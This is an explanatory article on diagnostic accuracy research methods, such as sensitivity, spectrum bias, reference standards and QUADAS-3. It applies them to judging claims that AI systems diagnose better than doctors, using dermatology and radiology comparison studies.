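# What diagnostic accuracy research shows about claims that AI outperforms human experts

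## What is a diagnostic accuracy study, and why read an AI-versus-expert claim as one?

A Microsoft AI tool found the right diagnosis in difficult medical cases more than twice as often as general physicians did, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). Headlines about AI systems outperforming human experts on the same problems are now common.

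A diagnostic accuracy study measures how often a medical test gives the right answer. The test may be a blood test, a scan, a questionnaire or a doctor's opinion. Researchers apply it to a group of people, use a better method to find out who is really ill, and count how often the two agree. Medical researchers have spent decades examining the method, because a careless design can make a test look much better, or sometimes worse, than it will be in a clinic. Much of what they learned applies directly to comparisons between AI and experts, since an AI system that names a disease is a test, and so is the doctor it is compared with.

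### The two-by-two table

STARD, a reporting checklist first published in 2003, sets out the standard vocabulary for these studies. The revised version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), defines the index test as the test under evaluation and the target condition as the disease or condition it should detect. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether someone has the target condition. If an AI system looks for breast cancer on mammograms, its reading is the index test, breast cancer is the target condition, and the reference standard might be a biopsy, or some years of follow-up for women who had no biopsy.

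Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. The test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 true positives | 180 false positives | 270 |
| Test negative | 10 false negatives | 720 true negatives | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the test flags, here 90 out of 100. Specificity is the share of people without the illness whom it doesn't flag, here 720 out of 900. The other 180 are false alarms, a false positive rate of 20%. These figures come from reading down the columns. A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely they are to be ill, which comes from reading across the row. This is the positive predictive value, 90 out of 270, or 33%. So although the test catches 90% of ill people, two in three of its positive results are wrong.

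Prevalence, the share of tested people who have the target condition, explains the gap. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* defines the likelihood ratio of a positive result as sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which here is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. A positive result is therefore 4.5 times as likely in an ill person as in someone without the illness. Before the test, the odds of illness were 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4.5 gives odds of 1 to 2, which is a probability of one third. If only 10 people in the 1,000 were ill, the same test would give 9 true positives and 198 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to 4%. If researchers recruited 100 ill people and 100 healthy ones, the positive predictive value would be 90 out of 110, or 82%, because of the ratio they chose. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) therefore warn in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies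 in Radiology* that a study cannot measure predictive values directly if its investigators set the ratio of ill to healthy people.

News reports usually give a single figure, "accuracy", which is the share of all results that are right. In the example it is 810 out of 1,000, or 81%, which is lower than the 90% a test would score if it classified everybody as healthy.

The diagnostic odds ratio is a better single figure. Among the ill, the odds of a positive result are 90 to 10, or 9. Among the others, they are 180 to 720, or 0.25. Dividing 9 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of 36, whereas an uninformative test would score 1. Suzuki (2006), in *Conditional Relative Odds Ratio and Comparison of Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, compared several summaries of the two-by-two table and favoured the odds ratio for comparing tests because prevalence does not affect it. However, tests with the same odds ratio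 can make different errors. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity also scores 36, but in this clinic it would miss 20 ill people instead of 10 and raise 90 false alarms instead of 180. Which test is better depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm.

None of these figures is a fixed property of a test. Bossuyt and colleagues point out that sensitivity and specificity vary between settings, depending on how patients present and which tests they have already had. An unrepresentative mix of patients can therefore make a study's estimates of both misleading, a problem known as spectrum bias.

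### Two index tests on the same cases

An AI-versus-expert study has two index tests, the AI and the expert. In *QUADAS-C*, a tool for appraising comparisons between tests, Yang, Mallett and colleagues describe two preferred designs. In both, every participant gets the reference standard, and each participant either gets both index tests or is randomly assigned to one. Neither index test may be the reference standard. That rule is easy to break when doctors are being compared with AI, because researchers so often use doctors' opinions as the reference standard.

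Giving both tests to the same people ensures that neither gets easier patients. It can also show how many of the same cases they catch, which two separate percentages can't. Suppose the AI flags 90 of 100 ill people and the doctors flag 80. They might both catch the same 76, with the AI alone catching 14, the doctors alone catching 4, and both missing 6. Using both would then catch 94, four more than the AI alone, though it would also combine their false alarms. Or the AI might catch all 80 of the doctors' cases and ten more, in which case the doctors would add nothing.

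Reviewers of AI research have already begun to translate the diagnostic terms. Dashti, Khosraviani and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions*, treated the sampling of exam questions as the selection of participants, the prompting and scoring of the model as the index test, and the official answer key or expert consensus as the reference standard. Gendler, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, made nearly the same translation. Adding the human side gives this correspondence:

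| Diagnostic study | AI-versus-expert study | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Patient records, written case descriptions, exam questions, coding tasks | Where they came from and who chose them |
| One index test | The AI system, including model version, prompt, settings and tools | Whether anyone adjusted these after seeing results |
| The other index test | The human panel, including its instructions, time limit and tools | Whether these are the experts the headline suggests |
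| Target condition | The disease, correct solution or ability in question | Whether the headline is about the same thing |
| Reference standard | The answer key, expert consensus or later course of the illness | How often it is wrong, and who had a hand in it |
| Interpretation of the result | The grader, human or AI, who decides whether an answer matches the key | Whether the grader knew whose answer it was |

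The last row matters more for AI than for most laboratory tests. A blood test returns a number, but a language model and a doctor both answer in words, so somebody has to decide whether "pneumonia" counts as right when the answer key lists "Legionnaires' disease". Both review teams assessed this scoring under the index test and checked whether the scoring rules were set beforehand.

In one comparison from Gendler and colleagues' review, ChatGPT-4 read about 36 of 40 electrocardiogram vignettes correctly and emergency physicians read about 31. In diagnostic accuracy terms, the vignettes are the participants, the model and the physicians are the index tests, and the correct readings are the reference standard. Some research teams now explicitly use this design. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis (2026)* presents VALID, a diagnostic accuracy evaluation built on records from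 Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital in Johannesburg. Expert panels reviewed 300 cases to supply the reference standard for ten AI models. The same standard could then be used to assess the diagnoses that doctors had given on the wards.

Outside medicine, AI is usually tested with benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks? (2025)* defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that represents some task or ability. The datasets provide both the cases and the reference standard. If people also take the test, their results provide the human baseline.

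Tests of AI on exam questions only partly fit the diagnostic accuracy framework. Every exam question has a right answer, so there is no equivalent of a healthy group from which to calculate specificity. For example, the pooled accuracy of 63.7% that Dashti and colleagues report for language models across 39 dental studies is only the proportion of answers that were correct. A language model may also have been trained on the exam questions, a problem a blood test cannot have. Guni, Sounderajah and colleagues (2024), in *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI*, argued that the general appraisal tool of the time did not cover problems specific to AI, and planned a version, QUADAS-AI, that would.

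### Risk of bias and applicability

A study can mislead readers if its numbers are wrong, or if they are correct but don't apply to the reader's question. Appraisers assess these problems separately, calling the first risk of bias and the second applicability.

Pavlou and colleagues define bias as a systematic departure from the true value, so repeating the study does not average it away. Imprecision is random scatter, which shrinks as the sample grows. A sensitivity of 90% measured on 100 ill people is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 83% to 94%. Testing 10,000 ill people would make that range much narrower but would not reduce any bias, so a very large AI study may produce a precise estimate that is wrong.

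Applicability depends on what the reader wants to know. A careful study using dental exam questions is good evidence of how language models do on dental exams, but poor evidence of how they would do with patients. A study's applicability can also decline as newer models are released. Dashti and colleagues ran their search in January 2025 and found mostly studies of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, which were several generations old when the review appeared in May 2026. The estimates may be sound for those models but far too low for current ones.

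Either kind of fault can favour either side. Finding one in a study that favours the AI weakens the support for the claim but does not establish that the doctors were better. Faults on the two sides may partly offset each other, but Yang and colleagues caution that this is hard to predict, and they rate a comparison as having a low risk of bias only if each test separately does.

### QUADAS-3

The current tool for making these judgments is QUADAS-3, which Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026), in *QUADAS-3*, published in February 2026. The letters stand for Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies. Its intended users are people writing systematic reviews, who must decide how far to believe each of many studies, though the procedure works just as well on one study behind one headline. It has six phases:

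1. State the question that the review should answer.
2. Define the ideal test accuracy trial for that question.
3. Draw a flow diagram for the study, following the participants through it.
4. Choose which of the study's accuracy estimates to assess.
5. Assess each chosen estimate for risk of bias and for applicability.
6. Make an overall judgment of each estimate.

According to the University of Bristol, whose researchers led the work, reviewers complete the first two phases once per review, before they turn to any individual study. This order matters because someone who reads the study first will tend to accept its cases and answer key as the natural ones.

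In the fifth phase, reviewers look for bias in four domains. *Participants* covers how cases got into the study, *index test* covers how people ran and interpreted the test, *target condition* covers how they established who had the condition, and *analysis* covers what they did with the results. Reviewers also rate applicability in every domain except analysis. Short signalling questions guide each rating. One such question in QUADAS-2, the previous version, was whether the researchers had decided in advance the score above which a result counts as positive (the threshold).

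Reviewers using QUADAS-3 rate individual estimates of accuracy, rather than whole studies as they did with QUADAS-2. This is an improvement for AI research because one paper often contains dozens of estimates. The VALID team, for example, varied how much information the models received and whether a human panel or a jury of language models did the scoring. Some of the resulting estimates may be more trustworthy than others, but a headline normally includes only one.

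*Piloting QUADAS-3* (Tomlinson, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers who tried the tool liked rating single estimates and using the idea of an ideal trial. This is evidence that people find the tool usable, but it doesn't show whether the ratings identify the studies with wrong numbers. For comparisons, there is little evidence that they do. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the questions in QUADAS-C, their extension of QUADAS-2, rest mainly on expert consensus and theory.

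### The ideal trial for "this AI diagnoses better than doctors"

The ideal test accuracy trial is an imaginary study that gives reviewers a fixed standard for judging real ones. It need not be affordable, and parts of it may be unethical, since doctors cannot order a risky biopsy for a person who seems well just to complete a study's data.

The claim first needs to specify which AI system, which doctors, and which patients it covers. Bossuyt and colleagues distinguish several roles a test can have, including replacing an existing test, adding to it, or sorting patients beforehand. "Better than doctors" sounds like a claim about replacement. Testing the AI as a doctor's assistant would take a different trial, comparing doctors with and without it.

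The study would enroll consecutive patients, meaning everyone who met the entry criteria in the intended setting over a fixed period, such as all adults who came to an emergency department with chest pain between March and June. This stops researchers from choosing which eligible patients to include. It also brings in the routine cases, the unclear cases and the people with nothing wrong that the AI would have to assess in use.

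Every patient would then get both tests. The doctors and the AI would work from the same information, and neither would see the other's answer. If taking one test could change the result of the other, the researchers would instead assign each patient to one test at random. For example, a patient who has already told the story to a doctor may tell it better to a chatbot.

In a well-designed study, every patient would get the same reference standard, and the people applying it would not know the AI's answer or the doctors'. Giving the full work-up only to patients with a positive result would cause verification bias. If the treating doctor's own diagnosis served as the reference standard, the doctor would almost always be scored as correct, which would bias the comparison against the AI. Pavlou and colleagues give an example of good practice from radiology, in which two radiologists interpreted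 virtual images of the bladder before anyone performed the conventional examination that served as the reference standard, so they could not have known its result.

The researchers would also fix every threshold before seeing any results. Choosing the cut-off afterwards makes a test look more accurate than it is, especially in a small study. For a language model, they would also fix the prompt, the model version and the number of attempts in advance. A team that tries ten prompts on the test cases and reports the best one makes the same mistake as choosing a cut-off afterwards, and this time the error favours the AI.

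Finally, the analysis would include everyone who entered the trial, even patients for whom the AI or the doctor gave no usable answer. The cautious rule counts an unclear result as an error. Pavlou and colleagues describe a pooled analysis of heart scans in which the area under the curve was 0.93 under this rule and 0.96 to 0.99 under more lenient ones. This measure summarises accuracy over all possible thresholds, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A difference that large could change the result of a close comparison between an AI that always answers and doctors who sometimes decline to.

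Even this trial would measure only accuracy. It would take a treatment trial to show whether patients live longer or suffer less when the AI makes the diagnosis, and Yang and colleagues exclude such questions from their tool.

Most published studies fall short at the first step, choosing patients. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review that used QUADAS-AI, rated 24 of its 31 studies at high risk of bias, chiefly because they used invented vignettes or hand-picked questions instead of consecutive real patients. Ratings in the other domains were mostly good. VALID comes closer, with real inpatients and an expert panel, but it is retrospective. Its models worked from records that hospital staff had already compiled, so they didn't have to decide what to ask, examine and order, which may be a good part of the diagnostic work.

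## Can the choice of cases decide who wins?

Convenient sources of cases for testing an AI system against doctors, such as teaching files and published case reports, rarely contain the mix of patients who come to a clinic. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that a study may overstate how well a test confirms or rules out a disease unless it includes a broad enough range of people with and without that disease. Their examples included carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker that doctors had hoped would detect bowel cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, intended for bacterial infections. Both had caused early optimism and then disappointment.

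The 1978 article did not use the phrase "spectrum bias". Pavlou and colleagues note that some researchers prefer "spectrum effect", because a figure from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. It misleads only when somebody applies it to other patients.

Suppose a blood test detects 95% of advanced cancers but 60% of early ones. In a clinic where 70% of the cancers are early, its sensitivity is 70.5%. Researchers who recruit from a cancer ward, where 90% of the cancers are advanced, will measure 91.5%. The choice of people without cancer can raise specificity in the same way. If the test is negative in 98% of healthy volunteers but in only 75% of people whose symptoms come from some other bowel disease, a study that uses volunteers as its comparison group will report a specificity of 98%. In the clinic, where everybody has symptoms, it will be 75%. Pavlou and colleagues call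 the patients with advanced cancer the "sickest of the sick" and the volunteers the "healthiest of the healthy". The same effect can occur with an AI system that reads scans, since large tumours are easier to see than small ones and a normal scan is easier to recognise as cancer-free than one with a harmless scar.

### Separate recruitment and consecutive patients

Studies usually end up with extreme groups because the researchers recruited ill and healthy people separately, which is called a case-control design. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching text, explains that such a study tends to collect people whose diagnosis is unusually clear, because it does not begin with people whose diagnosis is unknown. Developers of medical AI often use this design at first because it is convenient. The resulting test set may contain few of the conditions that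 resemble the disease and few patients with several illnesses.

Enrolling consecutive patients avoids much of this. Pavlou and colleagues compare studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. A team that enrolled consecutive patients found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%, whereas studies with other samples reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 92% to 100%. Those studies may have left out complex cases, people who were hard to scan, or unclear results. Different staff also did the scanning, so selection may not explain the whole gap. Across many published studies, recruiting people with and without a disease separately inflates measured accuracy considerably.

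Studies that enrol consecutive patients can still be selective about which cases they include. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, reviewed 11 melanoma studies, all of which enrolled consecutive patients. Nine included only lesions that were pigmented, melanocytic (arising from pigment cells) or already suspected of being melanoma. The reviewers think this made sensitivity look too high and specificity too low, because it left out the many harmless lesions seen in ordinary practice. Including healthy volunteers, by contrast, makes specificity look too high. Dermatologists and AI performed about equally, with pooled sensitivities of 78.6% and 80.9% respectively and specificities of about 75%. It is hard to say whether the preselection favoured the dermatologists or the AI. But where lesions were included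 only if a doctor suspected melanoma, a melanoma that no doctor suspected could not count against the doctors or in favour of an AI that would have caught it.

A nested case-control study, which takes its patients with and without the disease from a single group suspected of having it, is sound. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, began with 1,295 consecutive patients whose family doctors suspected a clot in the leg. Every patient had a D-dimer blood test and then the reference standard, an ultrasound that was repeated after a week if the first was normal. By that standard, 289 patients had a clot and 1,006 did not. The researchers then imitated a cheaper study by keeping all 289 patients with clots and drawing random samples of the others, 100 times at each of four sampling ratios. On average, the D-dimer test's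 accuracy figures in these samples were almost the same as in the full group, where its sensitivity was 94% and its specificity 38%.

Using one control for each case inflated the blood test's positive predictive value. The test was abnormal in 271 of the 289 patients with clots and in about 178 of the 289 without, which gives a positive predictive value of 60%, twice the true 30%. The researchers could correct this because they knew they had drawn the 289 controls from 1,006 patients without clots. Counting each control about 3.5 times brought the figure back to 30%.

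The design works if the ill and the healthy come from one defined group of people with the same suspected condition, everyone in that group gets the reference standard, and the controls are a random sample of known size. It could suit comparisons between AI and experts, because experts' time is expensive. For example, radiologists might read the scans of everyone with cancer in a screening programme and a random tenth of the normal scans. Studies that pick cases from a hospital archive usually don't meet these conditions, because doctors order the reference standard for only some patients, often based on earlier results.

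### How the ranking can reverse

If a poor choice of cases raised everybody's score equally, it would not matter much to a contest. However, doctors and AI systems may have different strengths. Suppose doctors diagnose 95% of common conditions correctly and 30% of rare ones, while an AI diagnoses 88% and 70%. Their overall scores then depend on how many rare cases the researchers include:

| Rare cases in the test set | Doctors | AI | Who leads |
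|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.5% | 86.2% | Doctors, by 2.3 points |
| 50% | 62.5% | 79.0% | AI, by 16.5 points |
| 90% | 36.5% | 71.8% | AI, by 35.3 points |

If *r* is the share of rare cases, the doctors score 95 − 65*r* and the AI scores 88 − 18*r*. The scores are equal when 47*r* = 7, so the AI takes the lead once rare cases exceed about 15%. Neither the doctors' ability nor the AI's changes between rows of the table, and each row is correct for its own mix of cases. Using the bottom row to support a claim about a clinic that resembles the top one is a problem of applicability.

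Giving both sides the same cases ensures that a contender who is better at both common and rare cases wins whatever the mix, though it does not prevent the reversal. If the two sides get different mixes, even that contender can lose. An AI that scored 97% on common cases and 70% on rare ones would beat these doctors at both, but on a test set with 90% rare cases it would score 72.7%, which looks worse than the 88.5% the doctors get on an ordinary mix. Comparing an AI's result on a hard test with a human figure from another study can therefore be badly unfair to the AI.

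The remedy is to report accuracy separately for each kind of case, so that readers can recalculate the total for their own patients. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a skin AI that moves from telemedicine cases to photographs from other settings. Recalculation assumes that accuracy on each condition stays the same across settings, which may not be true if the cameras or the patients' skin tones differ. It also requires enough rare cases to measure accuracy on them. A hundred consecutive patients might include ten, and seven correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy from about 40% to 89%. It is therefore reasonable for researchers to add rare cases, as long as they don't report one total as if the mix were natural.

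### Dermatologists and AI on 1,117 skin lesions

In June 2026 Julien Anriot, Luc Thomas and colleagues published a comparison in *JAMA Dermatology* that deliberately widened the range of cases. Besides melanomas and moles, it included other cancers, harmless growths that can be mistaken for cancer, and very rare tumours such as Merkel cell carcinoma. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, Thomas explains that the team did this because most earlier contests seemed to them unfair to humans, as they did not resemble a consultation with a real patient.

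The cases came from a test that the team had developed years earlier to assess students. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes 1,117 cases, each with the patient's details, the history of the lesion, an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic image (a magnified view of the skin). The images varied in quality as they do in practice. Between March 2023 and August 2025, 652 physicians took the test 1,092 times, assigning each lesion to one of nine diagnostic categories.

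The researchers tested three AI systems. One was an early convolutional neural network, the type of image classifier behind many older claims that AI matched dermatologists. The other two were versions of PanDerm, a newer model trained on a large and varied set of images. One version used only the dermoscopic image, and the other also used the ordinary photograph and the patient's details.

| Reader | Correct diagnosis among nine categories |
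|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years' dermoscopy experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photograph and patient details | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
| Early neural network | 56.7% |

The most experienced dermatologists performed best, with a statistically significant lead over the best AI. That AI matched physicians with 3 to 10 years' experience and beat those with less than 3. Whether AI outperformed doctors therefore depended on the doctors' experience, and it also depended on the task. When the task was only to classify lesions as benign or malignant, the image-only model had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82, against 0.65 for the physicians. The most experienced dermatologists still had the highest sensitivity.

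These results fit the explanation that earlier studies favoured AI through their choice of cases, but they do not prove it. The researchers did not report how the same physicians and models performed on an easy set of moles and melanomas, and they changed the image quality and the number of categories along with the lesions. PanDerm did worse with more information, which the researchers attributed partly to clinical photographs more complex than its training images. This suggests that unfamiliar images, as well as rare diseases, lowered its score.

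The test deliberately included rare and atypical tumours, which probably makes them more common there than in ordinary practice, and a lead of two percentage points could disappear with a different mix of cases. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) also reports that most of the readers were French and most of the patients were of European ancestry, with darker skin under-represented. The cancers that both versions of PanDerm missed included acral melanoma, which grows on the palms, the soles and under the nails. The study is good evidence against a general claim that AI has overtaken expert dermatologists, but much weaker evidence about which would do better in a clinic in Lagos or Mumbai.

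### Radiology's Last Exam

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, went much further in selecting difficult cases. They asked radiologists and trainees at several institutions to contribute hard cases, from which two experienced radiologists chose 50: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Each case had to be complex, be of a kind both radiologists had seen in the previous five years, and have a single unambiguous diagnosis based on the image alone. Datta and colleagues describe the set as "deliberately spectrum-biased".

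Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models each gave one diagnosis per image, without clinical history. The team ran every model three times in August 2025. Blinded experts awarded one point for an exact match and half a point for a partly correct answer. The radiologists scored 83% and the trainees 45%. GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, o3 23%, Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%.

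The abstract's conclusion that the models "fall far short of radiologists in challenging diagnostic cases" is a fair description of the result, but the way the team chose cases probably helped the radiologists. The team wanted cases that distinguish experts from novices, which are by definition cases that experts tend to get right. Two specialists also had to agree that each diagnosis was unambiguous, so a scan that baffles specialists was unlikely to qualify. The set is hard for trainees and for AI but not especially hard for board-certified radiologists, and some of the 53-point gap between those radiologists and GPT-5 may come from this selection. Measuring how much would require a random sample of difficult scans.

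The trainees' reported scores are also inconsistent. The paper gives their accuracy as 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which average to about 56% over the 50 cases. The overall figure of 45% is lower than all three, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. In November 2025 the team gave the same cases and prompt to a newer model. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface. Both results beat a trainee score of 45%, but if the trainees scored 56%, the first is lower and the second is about equal. The evidence that the newer model improved on GPT-5 is much stronger, because the cases and scoring rules were the same.

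A second version has replaced the original 50 cases with a set of 200 and allows the answer "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports results for 16 models. Readers state how confident they are, gain the most for a confident correct answer and lose just as much for a confident wrong one. On this scale the human experts scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. In plain accuracy, Gemini 3 Pro was almost level with the experts. The 30% from 2025 is therefore badly out of date as a measure of how well AI can read difficult scans, and the experts' remaining lead depends largely on knowing when to be less confident or answer "I don't know".

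### Keeping the cases that somebody failed

Other teams select for difficulty more directly, by trying out a large pool of questions on people or AI models and keeping the ones they get wrong. Suppose doctors and an AI each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the team keeps only the 30 questions the doctors missed, the doctors score zero on the new test, while the AI still gets about 21 of the 30, or 70%. The selection alone creates this gap, since the two were equally accurate on the full set. Keeping only the questions the AI missed would reverse the result.

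A fresh panel of equally able doctors would score above zero, because some of the first panel's mistakes were slips or personal gaps in knowledge. Similarly, a new model may do much better than its predecessor on questions chosen because the predecessor failed them, even if it is no better overall. Part of the rapid progress on such tests can therefore come from how the questions were chosen. Microsoft tested its diagnostic system on published journal cases, which may involve a milder form of this selection because journals favour cases that puzzled the doctors involved.

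*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) provides real figures, although its purpose was to study difficult images, not to compare AI with experts. The researchers trained neural networks of five designs on a public collection of skin images and found 823 images that all five misclassified, when about three at most would be expected if errors fell at random. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then examined 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Their accuracy was 29.6% on the difficult images and 66.2% on the others. Because of how the images were selected, the networks' scores on the two sets were necessarily 0% and 100%. Someone who published only one of these comparisons could therefore claim a clear win for either side, depending on which one they chose.

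The dermatologists' accuracy also fell sharply on the images that the networks failed, some of which were blurred, so some of the difficulty was shared. A filter favours one side less when both sides find the same cases hard. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, measured this overlap on 828 questions from Spain's entrance exams for specialist training. The correlation between the questions' difficulty for human candidates and for 12 configurations of language models was 0.40, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relation. The models got most questions right, which by itself weakens a correlation, but when the researchers simulated models that found the same questions hard as people did and were better at all of them, the correlation was still 0.63. Discarding the questions that people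 find easy would therefore remove many that are easy for models too, but it would lower the human score more.

The choice of cases can also favour people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 544 prompts that are simple for humans and surprising for a leading model to fail, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that required consistent success across repeated attempts and closely related prompts. The test is useful for finding unreliable behaviour, but it cannot show that AI is better than people, because it includes only tasks that people find easy.

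### The case for testing on hard cases

Datta and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that expert judgment matters most in difficult cases, where mistakes also do the most harm. This argument has considerable merit. Doctors who already get 95% of common cases right need little help with them, and a test set full of such cases would hide an AI's main benefit. In the worked example, with 1,000 patients of whom 100 have rare conditions, the doctors alone diagnose 885 correctly and the AI alone 862. If the doctors handled the common cases and the AI the rare ones, the total would be 925, so the AI would be valuable even though it does worse than the doctors overall.

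Doctors do not know in advance whether a patient has a rare disease or a common one. A doctor who mistakes a rare disease for a common one may see no reason to consult the AI. If doctors consult it about every patient, its weaker performance on common cases matters again. A test set of only unusual diagnoses also cannot show how often the AI would suggest an unusual diagnosis for someone with an ordinary complaint.

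A deliberately hard set can therefore support a claim about the cases it contains, such as "this model identified more of these 50 diagnoses than that one did". It can also show progress between models if nobody chose the cases because an earlier model failed them. It cannot show whether AI or doctors are better at diagnosing patients in general. To justify using AI for second opinions, researchers could enroll every case that doctors refer for a second opinion over several months. That set would be hard but would also include common diseases that only looked strange at first.

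## Who decides what the correct answer is?

Researchers need to know the correct answer to each case they have chosen, which can be hard to establish. Doctors refer a case for a second opinion because the answer isn't obvious, and it may not be obvious to the researchers either. The usual calculations nevertheless treat the reference standard, which supplies the correct answers, as perfect. Pavlou and colleagues point out that any disagreement then counts as a mistake by the index test (the test being evaluated), although reference standards that perfectly separate the ill from the well are rare. An AI's correct answer is therefore counted as a mistake when the reference standard is wrong.

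### How reference standards go wrong

| Reference standard | Typical error | Likely effect on a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue result | The needle misses the tumour | Counts against whichever side saw the tumour |
| Follow-up | Researchers stop too early and miss slow disease, or wait so long that they count new disease | Turns correct warnings into false alarms, or correct all-clears into misses |
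| Expert panel | Members share the same habits and blind spots | Favours whichever side thinks like the panel |
| Discharge diagnosis | It records what the treating doctors believed | Favours those doctors |
| Answer key | It contains mistakes, or omits acceptable alternatives | Counts against correct answers that the key lacks |
| Automated grader | It rejects correct answers in unfamiliar wording, or accepts wrong ones | Favours whichever side's style suits the grader |

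Short follow-up can distort both sensitivity and specificity. Pavlou and colleagues describe a review of MRI scans for early multiple sclerosis, in which the studies' average follow-up ranged from 7 months to 14 years. Studies with shorter follow-up tended to overstate sensitivity, probably because patients who fall ill quickly also have the clearest signs of disease on their scans. These studies also tended to understate specificity, because patients who would fall ill later were counted as healthy, and a scan that had correctly detected their disease early was counted as a false positive.

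An inaccurate laboratory test can also distort results when it is used as the correct answer. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers compared chest CT scans with a single PCR swab and found that CT had a sensitivity of 97% but a specificity of only 25%. Swabs can miss early infections, so some of the scans counted as false alarms were probably real cases.

### A perfect AI and an imperfect reference

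Suppose 1,000 people take part in a study and 200 of them are ill. The reference standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which is better than many real ones. It correctly identifies 180 of the ill people and wrongly labels 40 of the 800 well people as ill. Now suppose the AI makes no mistakes at all:

| | Reference standard: ill | Reference standard: well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
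| AI positive | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| AI negative | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The AI's apparent sensitivity is 180 out of 220, or 81.8%, and its apparent specificity is 760 out of 780, or 97.4%. All 60 of its apparent errors are mistakes in the reference standard.

The effect is much worse for rare conditions. If only 20 of the 1,000 people were ill, the same reference standard would find 18 of them and wrongly label 49 well people as ill. The perfect AI would identify only 18 of the 67 people labelled ill, giving it an apparent sensitivity of 27%.

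A system that copied every one of the reference standard's mistakes would have an apparent sensitivity and specificity of 100%, although the true figures would be 90% and 95%. In the group with 200 ill people, a doctor with the same true accuracy but unrelated mistakes would have an apparent sensitivity of 74.5% and an apparent specificity of 92.8%. The copying system would appear to beat this equally accurate doctor by 25.5 points of sensitivity, and to beat the perfect AI as well.

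The comparison is fairer if the AI's and the experts' mistakes are both unrelated to those of the reference standard. Both then look less accurate than they are, and the gap between them in sensitivity plus specificity shrinks (by about a fifth in this example), but the one with the higher total still comes out ahead. The order can reverse when one shares the reference standard's mistakes and the other does not.

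### Training and grading on the same labels

AI systems often share those mistakes because developers typically train them on most of a large collection of labelled images and test them on the rest. Testing on separate images stops an AI from scoring well by memorising them, but it can still learn the labellers' habits. If the labellers regularly called faint fractures normal, the AI can learn to do the same and its answers will count as correct, while a doctor who spots the fractures will be marked wrong. Random labelling errors are less of a problem because an AI can't easily learn to predict them.

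*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) tested how much a result can depend on the choice of labels. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI's help and once without, at least 28 days apart. The AI was trained on other X-rays from the same public repository, and the researchers chose the 50 so that the AI would be right on 70% of them. Judged by the repository's labels, AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain.

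The researchers then asked a radiologist and two radiology trainees to grade the images without seeing the original labels or the AI's answers. This panel graded 23 of the 50 images as uncertain, between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, the students scored 78.4% without AI and 80.8% with it, and the benefit was no longer significant in the main analysis.

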